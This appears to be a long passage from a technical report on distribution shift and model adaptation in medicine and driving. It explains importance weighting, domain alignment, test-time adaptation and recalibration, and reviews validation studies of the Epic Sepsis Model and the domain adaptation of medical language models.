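Σ p_S(x) × [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] × error(x) = Σ p_T(x) × error(x).

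Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 90% of them younger and 10% older, and wants a model for a clinic where the two groups are equally common.

| Group | Source patients | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 900 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 500 |
| Older | 100 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 500 |

The groups now count equally, but half of every result depends on 100 people. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

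1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360.

Weighted averages are therefore about as uncertain as ordinary averages over 360 patients.

The same weights can correct a test score. If a model is wrong for 4% of younger patients and 20% of older patients, its error on the source records is 5.6%. The weighted error is 12%, the rate the clinic should expect if patients of the same age are alike in both places.

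This kind of correction works only if the source contains every kind of input found in the target. If the hospital's records include no children, weighting cannot correct for their absence, because there are no children's records to weight.

Importance weighting is also harder with images, because developers cannot estimate the probability of a particular X-ray by counting how often it occurs. They can instead train a classifier to distinguish source from target images and use its output to estimate the ratio of target to source probability. If the classifier separates the two groups almost perfectly, nearly every source image gets a weight close to zero and a few images dominate the result. Importance weighting therefore suits a few well-understood variables, such as age and sex, better than raw images from two different scanners.

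### Correcting for a change in prevalence

When only the prevalence of a disease changes, the developer can correct the model's output without retraining it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease equal the prior odds, which depend on prevalence, multiplied by a factor that depends on the patient's findings. Under label shift, that factor stays the same. Hence

target odds = source odds × (target prior odds / source prior odds).

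Suppose a model assigns a patient a 30% risk in a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition. The patient's odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. At a clinic with a prevalence of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9, so they are one-eleventh as large. The patient's odds fall to 0.039, a risk of just under 4%. The correction preserves the ranking of patients, so AUROC stays the same. It works only if the model was well calibrated in the first hospital.

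The developer also needs to know the new prevalence, and can estimate it without labels from the alarm rate. A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 10.8% of patients when the prevalence is 1%, so if this system flags 10.8% of patients, the developer can infer that the prevalence is 1%.

But this calculation goes wrong if the images have changed too. Suppose a new scanner raises the false-positive rate from 10% to 15%. The system now flags about 15.8% of patients, and the same equation gives a prevalence of 7.2%, though the true figure is still 1%. The correction would then lower a predicted risk of 30% only to 23%. Because of this kind of error, Roschewitz and colleagues warn against correcting for prevalence when the change is in the images.

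### Making the two domains look alike

A neural network for images converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and then classifies the features. Feature alignment trains the network so that source and target features have similar distributions, while still classifying the labelled source examples correctly. CORAL penalises differences between the means and covariances of the source and target features. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) includes a second network that is trained to predict which domain the features came from, and training adjusts the features until those predictions fail.

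These methods lower the source error and the divergence. They also assume that the joint error stays small, so images with the same features must have the same label in both domains. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a simple example in which this assumption fails.

Suppose each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½. The rule "answer 1 between −½ and 1½" is always right in both domains, so the joint error is 0.

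Adding 1 to the negative inputs and subtracting 1 from the positive ones aligns the domains. Both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the divergence is 0. But the correct label is now 1 in the upper half of that range for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any classifier that is right about a value in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. The joint error has risen from 0 to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target case. Without the alignment, a threshold at −½ would have been right about half of them.

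Differences in prevalence cause errors even without such an arrangement. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, a classifier that uses them must flag the same share of patients in each. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the share of images labelled as pneumonia was 33 percentage points higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. With perfectly aligned features, the error rates at the two hospitals would therefore add up to at least 33%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment.

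They also trained DANN to transfer digit recognition between three image datasets with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the target rose within ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source continued to improve. A developer without target labels would see the source accuracy improve but would not see the target accuracy fall.

Other work supports this concern. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a case where an aligned classifier does worse than random guessing on the target, although ordinary training on the source would have worked. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that alignment can discard useful information without any penalty in the training objective. *Joint Contrastive Learning* cites an experiment in which the joint error was much higher with DANN features than with features from an ordinary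 pre-trained network.

Feature alignment can still help, but choosing a good adapted model without target labels is hard. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, trained many adapted models for seven transfers between sets of brain scans or chest X-rays. Models chosen using target labels averaged 90.8% accuracy. The best existing criterion that needs no target labels reached 81.5%, and a new one, which favours the model that agrees most with a consensus of other candidates, reached 84.5%. The 90.8% figure is somewhat inflated because the same target images were used to choose and score the models, but a hospital could still have an excellent adapted model and no reliable way to identify it.

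### Training on several domains

Domain generalisation uses no target data. The developer trains a model on data from several hospitals or cities and hopes that it will work in a new one. The simplest approach, empirical risk minimisation, pools all the examples and minimises the average error. Among the specialised methods, group DRO gives more weight to whichever domain has the highest error, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. IRM and similar methods assume that what stayed the same across the training domains will also hold in the new one.

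Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether the specialised methods were worth using. Their benchmark, DomainBed, compared plain training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets, using the same networks and the same search for good settings. Across 45,900 trained networks, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, and the best alternative, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point under any of the three ways they tried of choosing the settings. Earlier papers had often compared new methods with a poorly tuned baseline. *ERM++* (2023) improved plain training further by changing details such as training time and initialisation, and outperformed the specialised methods of its day on DomainBed datasets.

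Many DomainBed tasks are artificial, such as recognising cartoons after training on photographs. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. One task is detecting tumour tissue in slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. With plain training, the model correctly classified 93.2% of held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3% of images from the new one. Group DRO scored 68.4% at the new hospital, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%. Repeated runs varied by 6 to 8 percentage points, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but no method came close to restoring the lost accuracy.

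Group DRO did help on another WILDS task, detecting toxic online comments, where it raised the lowest accuracy for any demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The training data included every group and labelled them, as the method requires. This result is encouraging for a hospital that wants to protect a known minority among its own patients, but less so for one that receives a model from elsewhere.

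Later comparisons found similar results. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes plain training as "hard to beat" on DomainBed, on WILDS and in federated learning, where institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video, sound and vibration. The table shows some of the networks' average accuracies on unseen domains.

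| Task | Plain training | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in new collections of videos | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is too harsh for the motor faults and arguably for the kitchens. The larger problem is that the best method differed on nearly every task. One method led on several kitchen tests but came last on motor faults, below plain training. The "best" column therefore reflects a choice that a developer could make only after seeing target results.

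According to *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey of methods for labelling every pixel of an image, newer methods are mainly designed to preserve what a large pre-trained model has learned while fine-tuning it for the task. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) notes that these models already do well on tests like those in DomainBed, and that combining several models often brings substantial gains where specialised training methods do not. But *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites evidence that much of this apparent success comes from data contamination, meaning that the pre-training data already included material like the test images. A hospital's private scans are less likely to be in those data, so benchmark scores may overstate how well the model will do on them.

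### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is working, using the unlabelled inputs that arrive. Two simple methods illustrate the idea.

Many image networks standardise the activations in each layer using means and variances stored during training. BN-Adapt replaces these with ones computed from the current batch of target images. This removes the effect of equipment differences, such as a scanner that produces darker images, but it assumes that the difference comes from the equipment and not from the patients, which is false when a batch contains unusually many tumours.

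Tent adjusts a small set of scaling parameters to reduce the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability given to each class. Entropy is high when the probability is spread across many classes and zero when one class has all of it. Tent therefore relies on the most probable class usually being correct. When that class is wrong, the update makes the model more confident in the mistake. A model can also bring the entropy to zero by giving all the probability to the same class for every image.

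*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared twenty methods on seven types of medical image. The task was to outline organs, tumours or other structures. The Dice score measured overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1. Averaged over the seven types, the unadapted model scored 0.857 on held-out source images and 0.742 on target images. The most successful group of methods, which alter the image before the model processes it, raised the target score to 0.778, closing less than a third of the gap. Results varied widely between image types. In ultrasound, the same group raised the score from 0.481 to 0.576. In microscope images of tissue, only six of the twenty methods improved on the unadapted model, and thirteen did worse.

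*Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit for classifying tissue images, including images from five hospitals. Thirteen of the sixteen methods changed the average AUROC by 0.002 or less. The other three lowered it, one by 0.134.

In 54 of their 2,958 runs, AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its original value while the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew by more than five percentage points. A hospital that checked only AUROC would have missed this. Nearly all of these runs came from two methods that leave the main body of the network unchanged, so the heat maps that pathologists might inspect did not change either.

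### When the tested system is no longer the one in use

A validation study tests a model with fixed parameters, but under continual adaptation the parameters depend on every input the system has received since it was switched on. Two hospitals that install the same product will soon be running different models, and the same scan may get one answer on Monday and another on Friday. A car that has adapted to fog may still be using those parameters when it drives into sunshine. After an accident, investigators cannot reproduce the decision unless the operator saved the parameters in use at the time.

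Errors can also build up. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes how a model that adapts for a long time may collapse, meaning that it comes to predict only a few classes for all inputs. A ward alarm that relies on a collapsed model might never sound.

A model can adapt over many batches without collapsing. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods, including Tent and BN-Adapt, on 256 consecutive batches of small photographs with six kinds of severe corruption and found no lasting decline. Tent's accuracy on one kind of noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that noise returned after 160 other batches. But a hospital system might process 256 batches in weeks and stay in service for years.

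The available safeguards also have weaknesses. Resetting the model to its original parameters removes accumulated errors, but Lim and colleagues point out that a full reset also erases anything useful the model has learned, and that resetting on a fixed schedule ignores the actual risk of collapse. Another safeguard continually pulls the adapting model back towards the original. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) warns that this does harm when the original model itself fails under the new conditions, with accuracy as low as about 1%. It proposes weakening the pull when the original model's predictions become very uncertain, but this would not help if that model were confidently wrong.

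Monitoring could reveal a failure that the safeguards miss. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) develops an alarm for models that keep changing. With labels, the alarm sounds when the adapted model's error clearly exceeds the original model's error on source data by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Without labels, it uses the model's uncertainty in place of its error. The alarm worked well in the paper's experiments, but its statistical guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed failures. The guarantee also assumes that uncertain but correct predictions do not become much more common in the target data unless confident errors do too, and nobody can check this without labels. Methods such as Tent push models towards confidence, and a model that becomes confidently wrong may not set off the alarm.

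Where an error can injure someone, a safer course is to adapt the model once on stored target data, freeze it, and test it on labelled local cases before use. The same labels can also be used to recalibrate it. The frozen model will not adapt to later changes in the target data, and each update will need a new test, though some regulators accept a plan for updates in advance. The test should include the unadapted model, because most of the adapted models in the comparison on microscope images performed worse than the unadapted one.

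## Local retraining and alarm thresholds: a sepsis model in US hospitals

A hospital can use labelled local cases to change a model as well as to test it. The smallest change is to move the alarm threshold. Larger changes, in increasing order, are rescaling the predicted risks, re-estimating the model's coefficients and training a new model. Each can correct more problems than the one before but needs more data. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm used at hundreds of US hospitals, is a good case for judging these options. Its first version had the same coefficients everywhere, while hospitals can train its second version on their own records.

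### From a new threshold to a new model

A hospital sets an alarm threshold by running the model on past patients with known outcomes and choosing the score that gives an acceptable balance between missed cases and false alarms. The number of sepsis cases among those patients limits how precisely the hospital can measure this balance. With 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% could be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to 5 points takes about 370 cases, or more than 12,000 patients if 3% have sepsis. Changing the threshold does not improve how well the model ranks patients or correct predicted risks that are too high.

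Logistic recalibration changes the predicted risks. If p is the model's original prediction, the corrected prediction p′ satisfies

logit p′ = a + b logit p,

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. To find a and b, the hospital applies the old model to local patients and then fits a logistic regression that predicts their outcomes from logit p alone, as *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes. The intercept a raises or lowers all the risks together, and with b fixed at 1 it does the same job as the prevalence correction described earlier. A slope b below 1 makes extreme predictions less extreme. With a = −1 and b = 0.7, for example, predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% become 7%, 27% and 63%. Like the prevalence correction, recalibration leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as b is positive.

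Recalibration estimates only two numbers, but it still takes several hundred patients. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks and measured the average gap between predicted and true risk. For models developed on 500 patients, recalibrating with 100 local patients widened the gap, in one case from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. With 500 local patients, the gap stayed the same or shrank slightly, except where the original model was poor, in which case it shrank a lot. On real clinical data, recalibrating with 500 local patients largely repaired the calibration of models moved to a population with a different event rate.

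Recalibration can also harm a model that doesn't need it. In Ebrahim's study, logistic regression and two of the three neural networks were already fairly accurate when developed on 3,000 patients, and recalibrating them on 500 widened the gap by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Checking whether a model needs correction also takes data. In a simulation in *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020), a statistical test needed about 1,000 randomly chosen records for an 80% chance of detecting a model that required a correction of a = −0.41 and b = 0.8.

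Refitting keeps the same inputs but re-estimates the weight of each one. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* points out that this may be necessary when the inputs relate to the outcome differently in the new setting. For example, one hospital may order a lactate test for every feverish patient, and another only when a doctor already suspects sepsis, so an order would be a stronger sign of sepsis at the second hospital.

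With few cases, refitting can make a model worse. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) updated a model of death after lung transplantation every three months, using on average 456 patients and 60 deaths. Adjusting only the intercept gave an AUROC of 0.605, while refitting all 15 parameters gave 0.570, worse than the unchanged model's 0.603. When each update used two years of data, refitting did about as well as adjusting the intercept. Even with enough data, refitting may improve little on simpler recalibration. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* applied a model for early pregnancy at a new site, where its Brier score, an average squared error, was 0.286. Logistic recalibration reduced this to 0.267, and refitting to 0.266.

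Retraining builds a new model from local records and can learn combinations of inputs that the old model did not use. It also needs the most data. Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department encounters for its second sepsis model (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). Even this much data cannot make up for measurements that the hospital doesn't take. A retrained model also learns whatever definition of the outcome its developers chose, and how to define sepsis is disputed.

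### Version 1 and the dispute over what counts as sepsis

Sepsis is a severe immune response to infection that can damage organs. About 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year and about 270,000 die, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing.

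Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health record software, built version 1 of its sepsis model as a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic used data from 405,000 patient encounters to build it. Epic put the AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 and recommended an alarm threshold between 5 and 8.

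The University of Michigan study *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested version 1 of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays but caught only 843 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. In 183 of the cases it caught, the patient had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alarm might have brought forward.

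Epic disputed the findings, telling Pew that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. In a statement that Jercich quotes, it said the threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It argued that each health system must choose its own threshold. It also counted the 183 patients as a benefit, because staff might otherwise have missed them.

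Changing the threshold or applying logistic recalibration would not have changed the AUROC of 0.63. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but caught fewer than 33% of the cases.

Epic's point about definitions is stronger. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of two federal agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered its definition imprecise and of little clinical use. A model developed this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, so it may miss the patients whom doctors overlook.

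In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the timing matters. They analyzed 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which of version 1's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 6 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
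| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the septic stays, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, which exposed it to the leakage from late-recorded predictors described earlier. Early scores also use fewer test results, which may explain part of the fall. But a score that is no better than chance before treatment starts cannot help staff start treatment sooner.

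Epic responded to this study by telling Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the model had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*). An alarm with a poor AUROC could still save lives if it prompts staff to check patients. But the evidence on deaths is weak, because it comes from comparing patients before and after the alarm was introduced, and the hospital identified sepsis from billing codes. Greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record more mild cases, which alone would lower the death rate.

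Version 1 also performed poorly in Houston under a different definition of sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) used Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with a measurable decline in organ function. Across 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments, the alarm caught 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, with a PPV of 7.6%. Of the septic patients it flagged at any point in their stay, half were flagged only after sepsis had begun.

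Results also varied between hospitals. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Version 1 of the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people. Patel and colleagues give the AUROC for each hospital. It was 0.72 at the hospital with the least sepsis (4.0% of admissions), but only 0.54 and 0.56 at the two where about 12% of patients had it. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the possible causes.

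### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Version 2 replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It used the Sepsis-3 definition as the outcome and let hospitals train the model on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

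These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Each system had trained the model on its own past patients. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
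|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Of every 10,000 encounters at Michigan, 410 involve sepsis. The alarm catches 60% of these, or 246, and also flags 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630, so its PPV is 246 / (246 + 1,630), or 13%. MetroHealth's model ranked patients best, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

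Local training did not put the two hospitals' scores on a common scale. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with MetroHealth's threshold of 35, and MetroHealth would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. Wong and colleagues also chose each threshold on the same data they used to measure its performance. A hospital has to choose its threshold from past data, so the sensitivity it gets on new patients may differ from what it planned.

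Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and PPVs between 7% and 14%. Version 2 also depended much less on what doctors had already done. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. However, version 2's alarms were live during the study and may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis, which would inflate its measured performance.

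All these results exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using version 2's scores for them. Those scores vary too much. The excluded patients made up 9.8% of septic encounters at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. If they count as missed cases, the alarm's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. A limitations statement for the alarm should give the share of septic patients it cannot cover, even though staff may recognise many of them without an alarm because they become septic so soon after arriving.

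The study cannot show how much local training contributed, because every site had trained the model locally. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the version without local training, tested on 31,951 stays in three hospitals around Boston. That is within the range of the four locally trained models, which suggests that the other changes in version 2 account for much of the improvement. The comparison is rough because the scoring methods differed in detail.

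The Boston results also show a limit of using one threshold for all ages. At a score of 25, the alarm caught 35% of septic patients under 34 and falsely flagged 1% of the others in that age group. Among patients over 69, it caught 67% of those with sepsis and falsely flagged 32% of those without it. Separate thresholds could even out the sensitivity, but the false alarms among older patients are partly due to the model ranking their risk less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.75.

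### Why counting each stay once flatters the model

Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, but the AUROCs above treat each stay as a single prediction. Suppose a patient's score exceeds the threshold for an hour on the second day and the patient develops sepsis on the ninth. This counts as a success when the stay is treated as one prediction. If each score is instead judged by whether sepsis begins within the next four hours, the four high scores on day two are false alarms and the 16 low scores in the four hours before onset are misses. In Oregon, a quarter of the correct alarms came more than 81 hours before sepsis began.

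Differences in length of stay also improve the model's measured performance when each encounter counts once. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it. Patients without sepsis therefore had little time to set off a false alarm. For patients with sepsis, the calculation used only the last eight hours before onset, which left out any false alarms earlier in the stay.

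When Wong and colleagues scored every prediction with a four-hour limit, AUROCs fell to 0.75–0.86, sensitivity to 25–44%, and PPV to 2–4%. Staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 alarms to find one patient about to develop sepsis. This scoring is harsh, since an alarm five hours before onset counts as false although it might be useful. With a 12-hour limit, there were 21 to 35 alarms for each correct one.

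In Boston, scoring every prediction with an eight-hour limit lowered the AUROC of the version without local training from 0.86 to 0.62 and its PPV from 14.5% to about 4%. The lack of local training may explain part of this larger fall. But Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Pooling all the hours, as other studies do, can raise a model's AUROC if it gives high scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most common.

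Hospitals often silence repeated alarms to reduce the burden on staff. Wong and colleagues found that silencing alarms for eight hours after each one greatly reduced their number, although most of the remaining alarms were still false. In Boston, the same rule lowered the model's AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and the rule then suppresses the later, correct one. This does little harm if staff keep watching the patient after the first alarm, but if they dismiss it, they may get no second warning in time.

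### One model under three definitions of sepsis

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, another Boston health system, trained version 2 on about 250,000 local encounters and then ran it on 198,494 new ones without showing the scores to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's performance on the same patients under three definitions of sepsis. The researchers trained the model using Sepsis-3. SEP-1, which US hospitals use for quality reporting, requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Adult Sepsis Event, a public health definition, requires organ dysfunction and a sustained course of antibiotics.

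| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model has its highest AUROC under SEP-1, although it was trained on a different definition. Its PPV is much lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, so a hospital that buys the alarm to improve its SEP-1 quality scores should not plan its staffing around a PPV measured with Sepsis-3. Changing the definition shifts the AUROC in the table by at most 0.09, whereas in the dispute over version 1, Michigan's AUROC was 0.13 to 0.20 below Epic's. The timing of the scores therefore probably mattered more in that dispute than the definition did, though the two versions may respond differently to a change of definition.

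The overall AUROC of 0.89 also depends on which patients are included. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and almost none of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. The overall figure partly measures how well the model separates the very ill from people with minor complaints, which staff can do without it. Differences in case mix may also explain part of the variation between the four health systems, since MetroHealth's typical encounter lasted about five hours and Michigan's almost a day.

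Training on 250,000 encounters did not produce calibrated risks. Read as a percentage, the score differed from the observed frequency of Sepsis-3 by an average of about 5 percentage points, more than the overall frequency of 2.9%. Logistic recalibration could reduce this gap, and a system of this size has ample data for it, but recalibration would not help with false alarms. The PPV never exceeded 50%, even at high thresholds that few patients reached.

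### What local training costs a small hospital

Local training adapts the model to local patients and ways of recording data, and it lets a hospital choose the definition of sepsis that the model learns, if the supplier allows this. None of these studies compared the model with and without local training on the same patients, so they do not show how much the training improves accuracy. They also do not show that version 2 reduces deaths. A hospital with little data therefore has to decide whether local training is worth the effort it will require without knowing how large the gain will be.

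Mass General Brigham's figures illustrate how demanding local retraining can be. Its nine hospitals produced 250,000 training encounters in five months. Two of them are critical access hospitals, a US category of small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 11,215 encounters during the five-and-a-half-month test, 102 of them with sepsis. At that rate, one such hospital would need almost three years to collect the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends, only about 320 of them with sepsis. Treatment and record-keeping could change in the meantime. Staff must also match each model input to the hospital's own records and test the resulting model, because published figures from other hospitals describe different models.

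A small hospital in a larger system can pool data with the system's other hospitals. Mass General Brigham trained a model on data from all its hospitals. The model's AUROC at the two critical access hospitals was 0.89, the same as overall, but they had only 102 cases, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.86 and 0.92.

An independent hospital would do better to start with the version that has not been retrained locally and make the smaller changes. It should plan by the number of sepsis cases rather than patients. In many of Ebrahim's simulations, 500 patients were enough for recalibration, but they included at least 15 cases on average. At a hospital where 0.9% of patients have sepsis, 500 patients include about five cases. Such a hospital could correct the average predicted risk immediately if it knows its own incidence. In a year it would see about 100 cases, enough to set an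 alarm threshold and estimate its sensitivity to within 10 percentage points. It could keep the alarm silent until then.

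## Specialising large pre-trained models for medicine and driving

A hospital with too few records to train its own model can adapt one that a technology company has already trained on a large part of the public internet. These pre-trained models, also called foundation models, include the large language models behind chatbots. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. It learns a good deal of medicine this way, but a developer still has to fit it to a particular job, such as answering German doctors' questions while running on a hospital's own computers. The developer can change the model's weights (its learned parameters) or only the text it receives.

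### Changing the weights

Continued pre-training extends a model's next-token training with text from the new domain. It needs a great deal of text but no labels. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to pick 7.3 million medical documents out of a German web collection and trained three models on them. Average accuracy on German medical questions rose from 59.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. A general model with 24 billion weights scored 71.9% without this training, so the training closed a little under half of the gap between the two models.

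The usual drawback of specialising a model is that it loses earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The German models became worse at following instructions. Doll and colleagues partly restored this ability by merging each model with its original, interpolating between the two sets of weights. But merging had side effects. One merged model mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 before the medical training. The merged 24-billion-weight model beat its original on exam questions but lost to it when another language model compared their free-text answers.

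The same group then tracked eight smaller models through training in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026). An AI judge's preference for the adapted models' answers reached 90% of its final gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. Scores for clarity and engagement levelled off early, while those for factuality kept rising to the end. A developer who stops training when reviewers like the answers may therefore get a model that sounds medical but has not yet learned enough medicine. The difference in timing is only a tendency, since it rests on six models and has a p-value of 0.06.

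Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. It can work with thousands of examples instead of millions of documents, but someone has to write or check the examples, because the model will copy any mistakes in them. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, demonstrated this with example answers that named an invented drug, "AHA-Medicine", as the most powerful medicine of 2026. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning learned to name the drug but never learned to recognise it as fictitious, although it could earn the full reward only by doing so.

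Low-rank adapters (LoRA) make fine-tuning cheaper. The developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it, so that the layer uses

W + BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B and A together contain only 131,072. A hospital could store a separate adapter for each department and use them all with one base model. The data requirements are those of ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter is only valid with the exact W on which the developer trained it, which matters when another company controls W.

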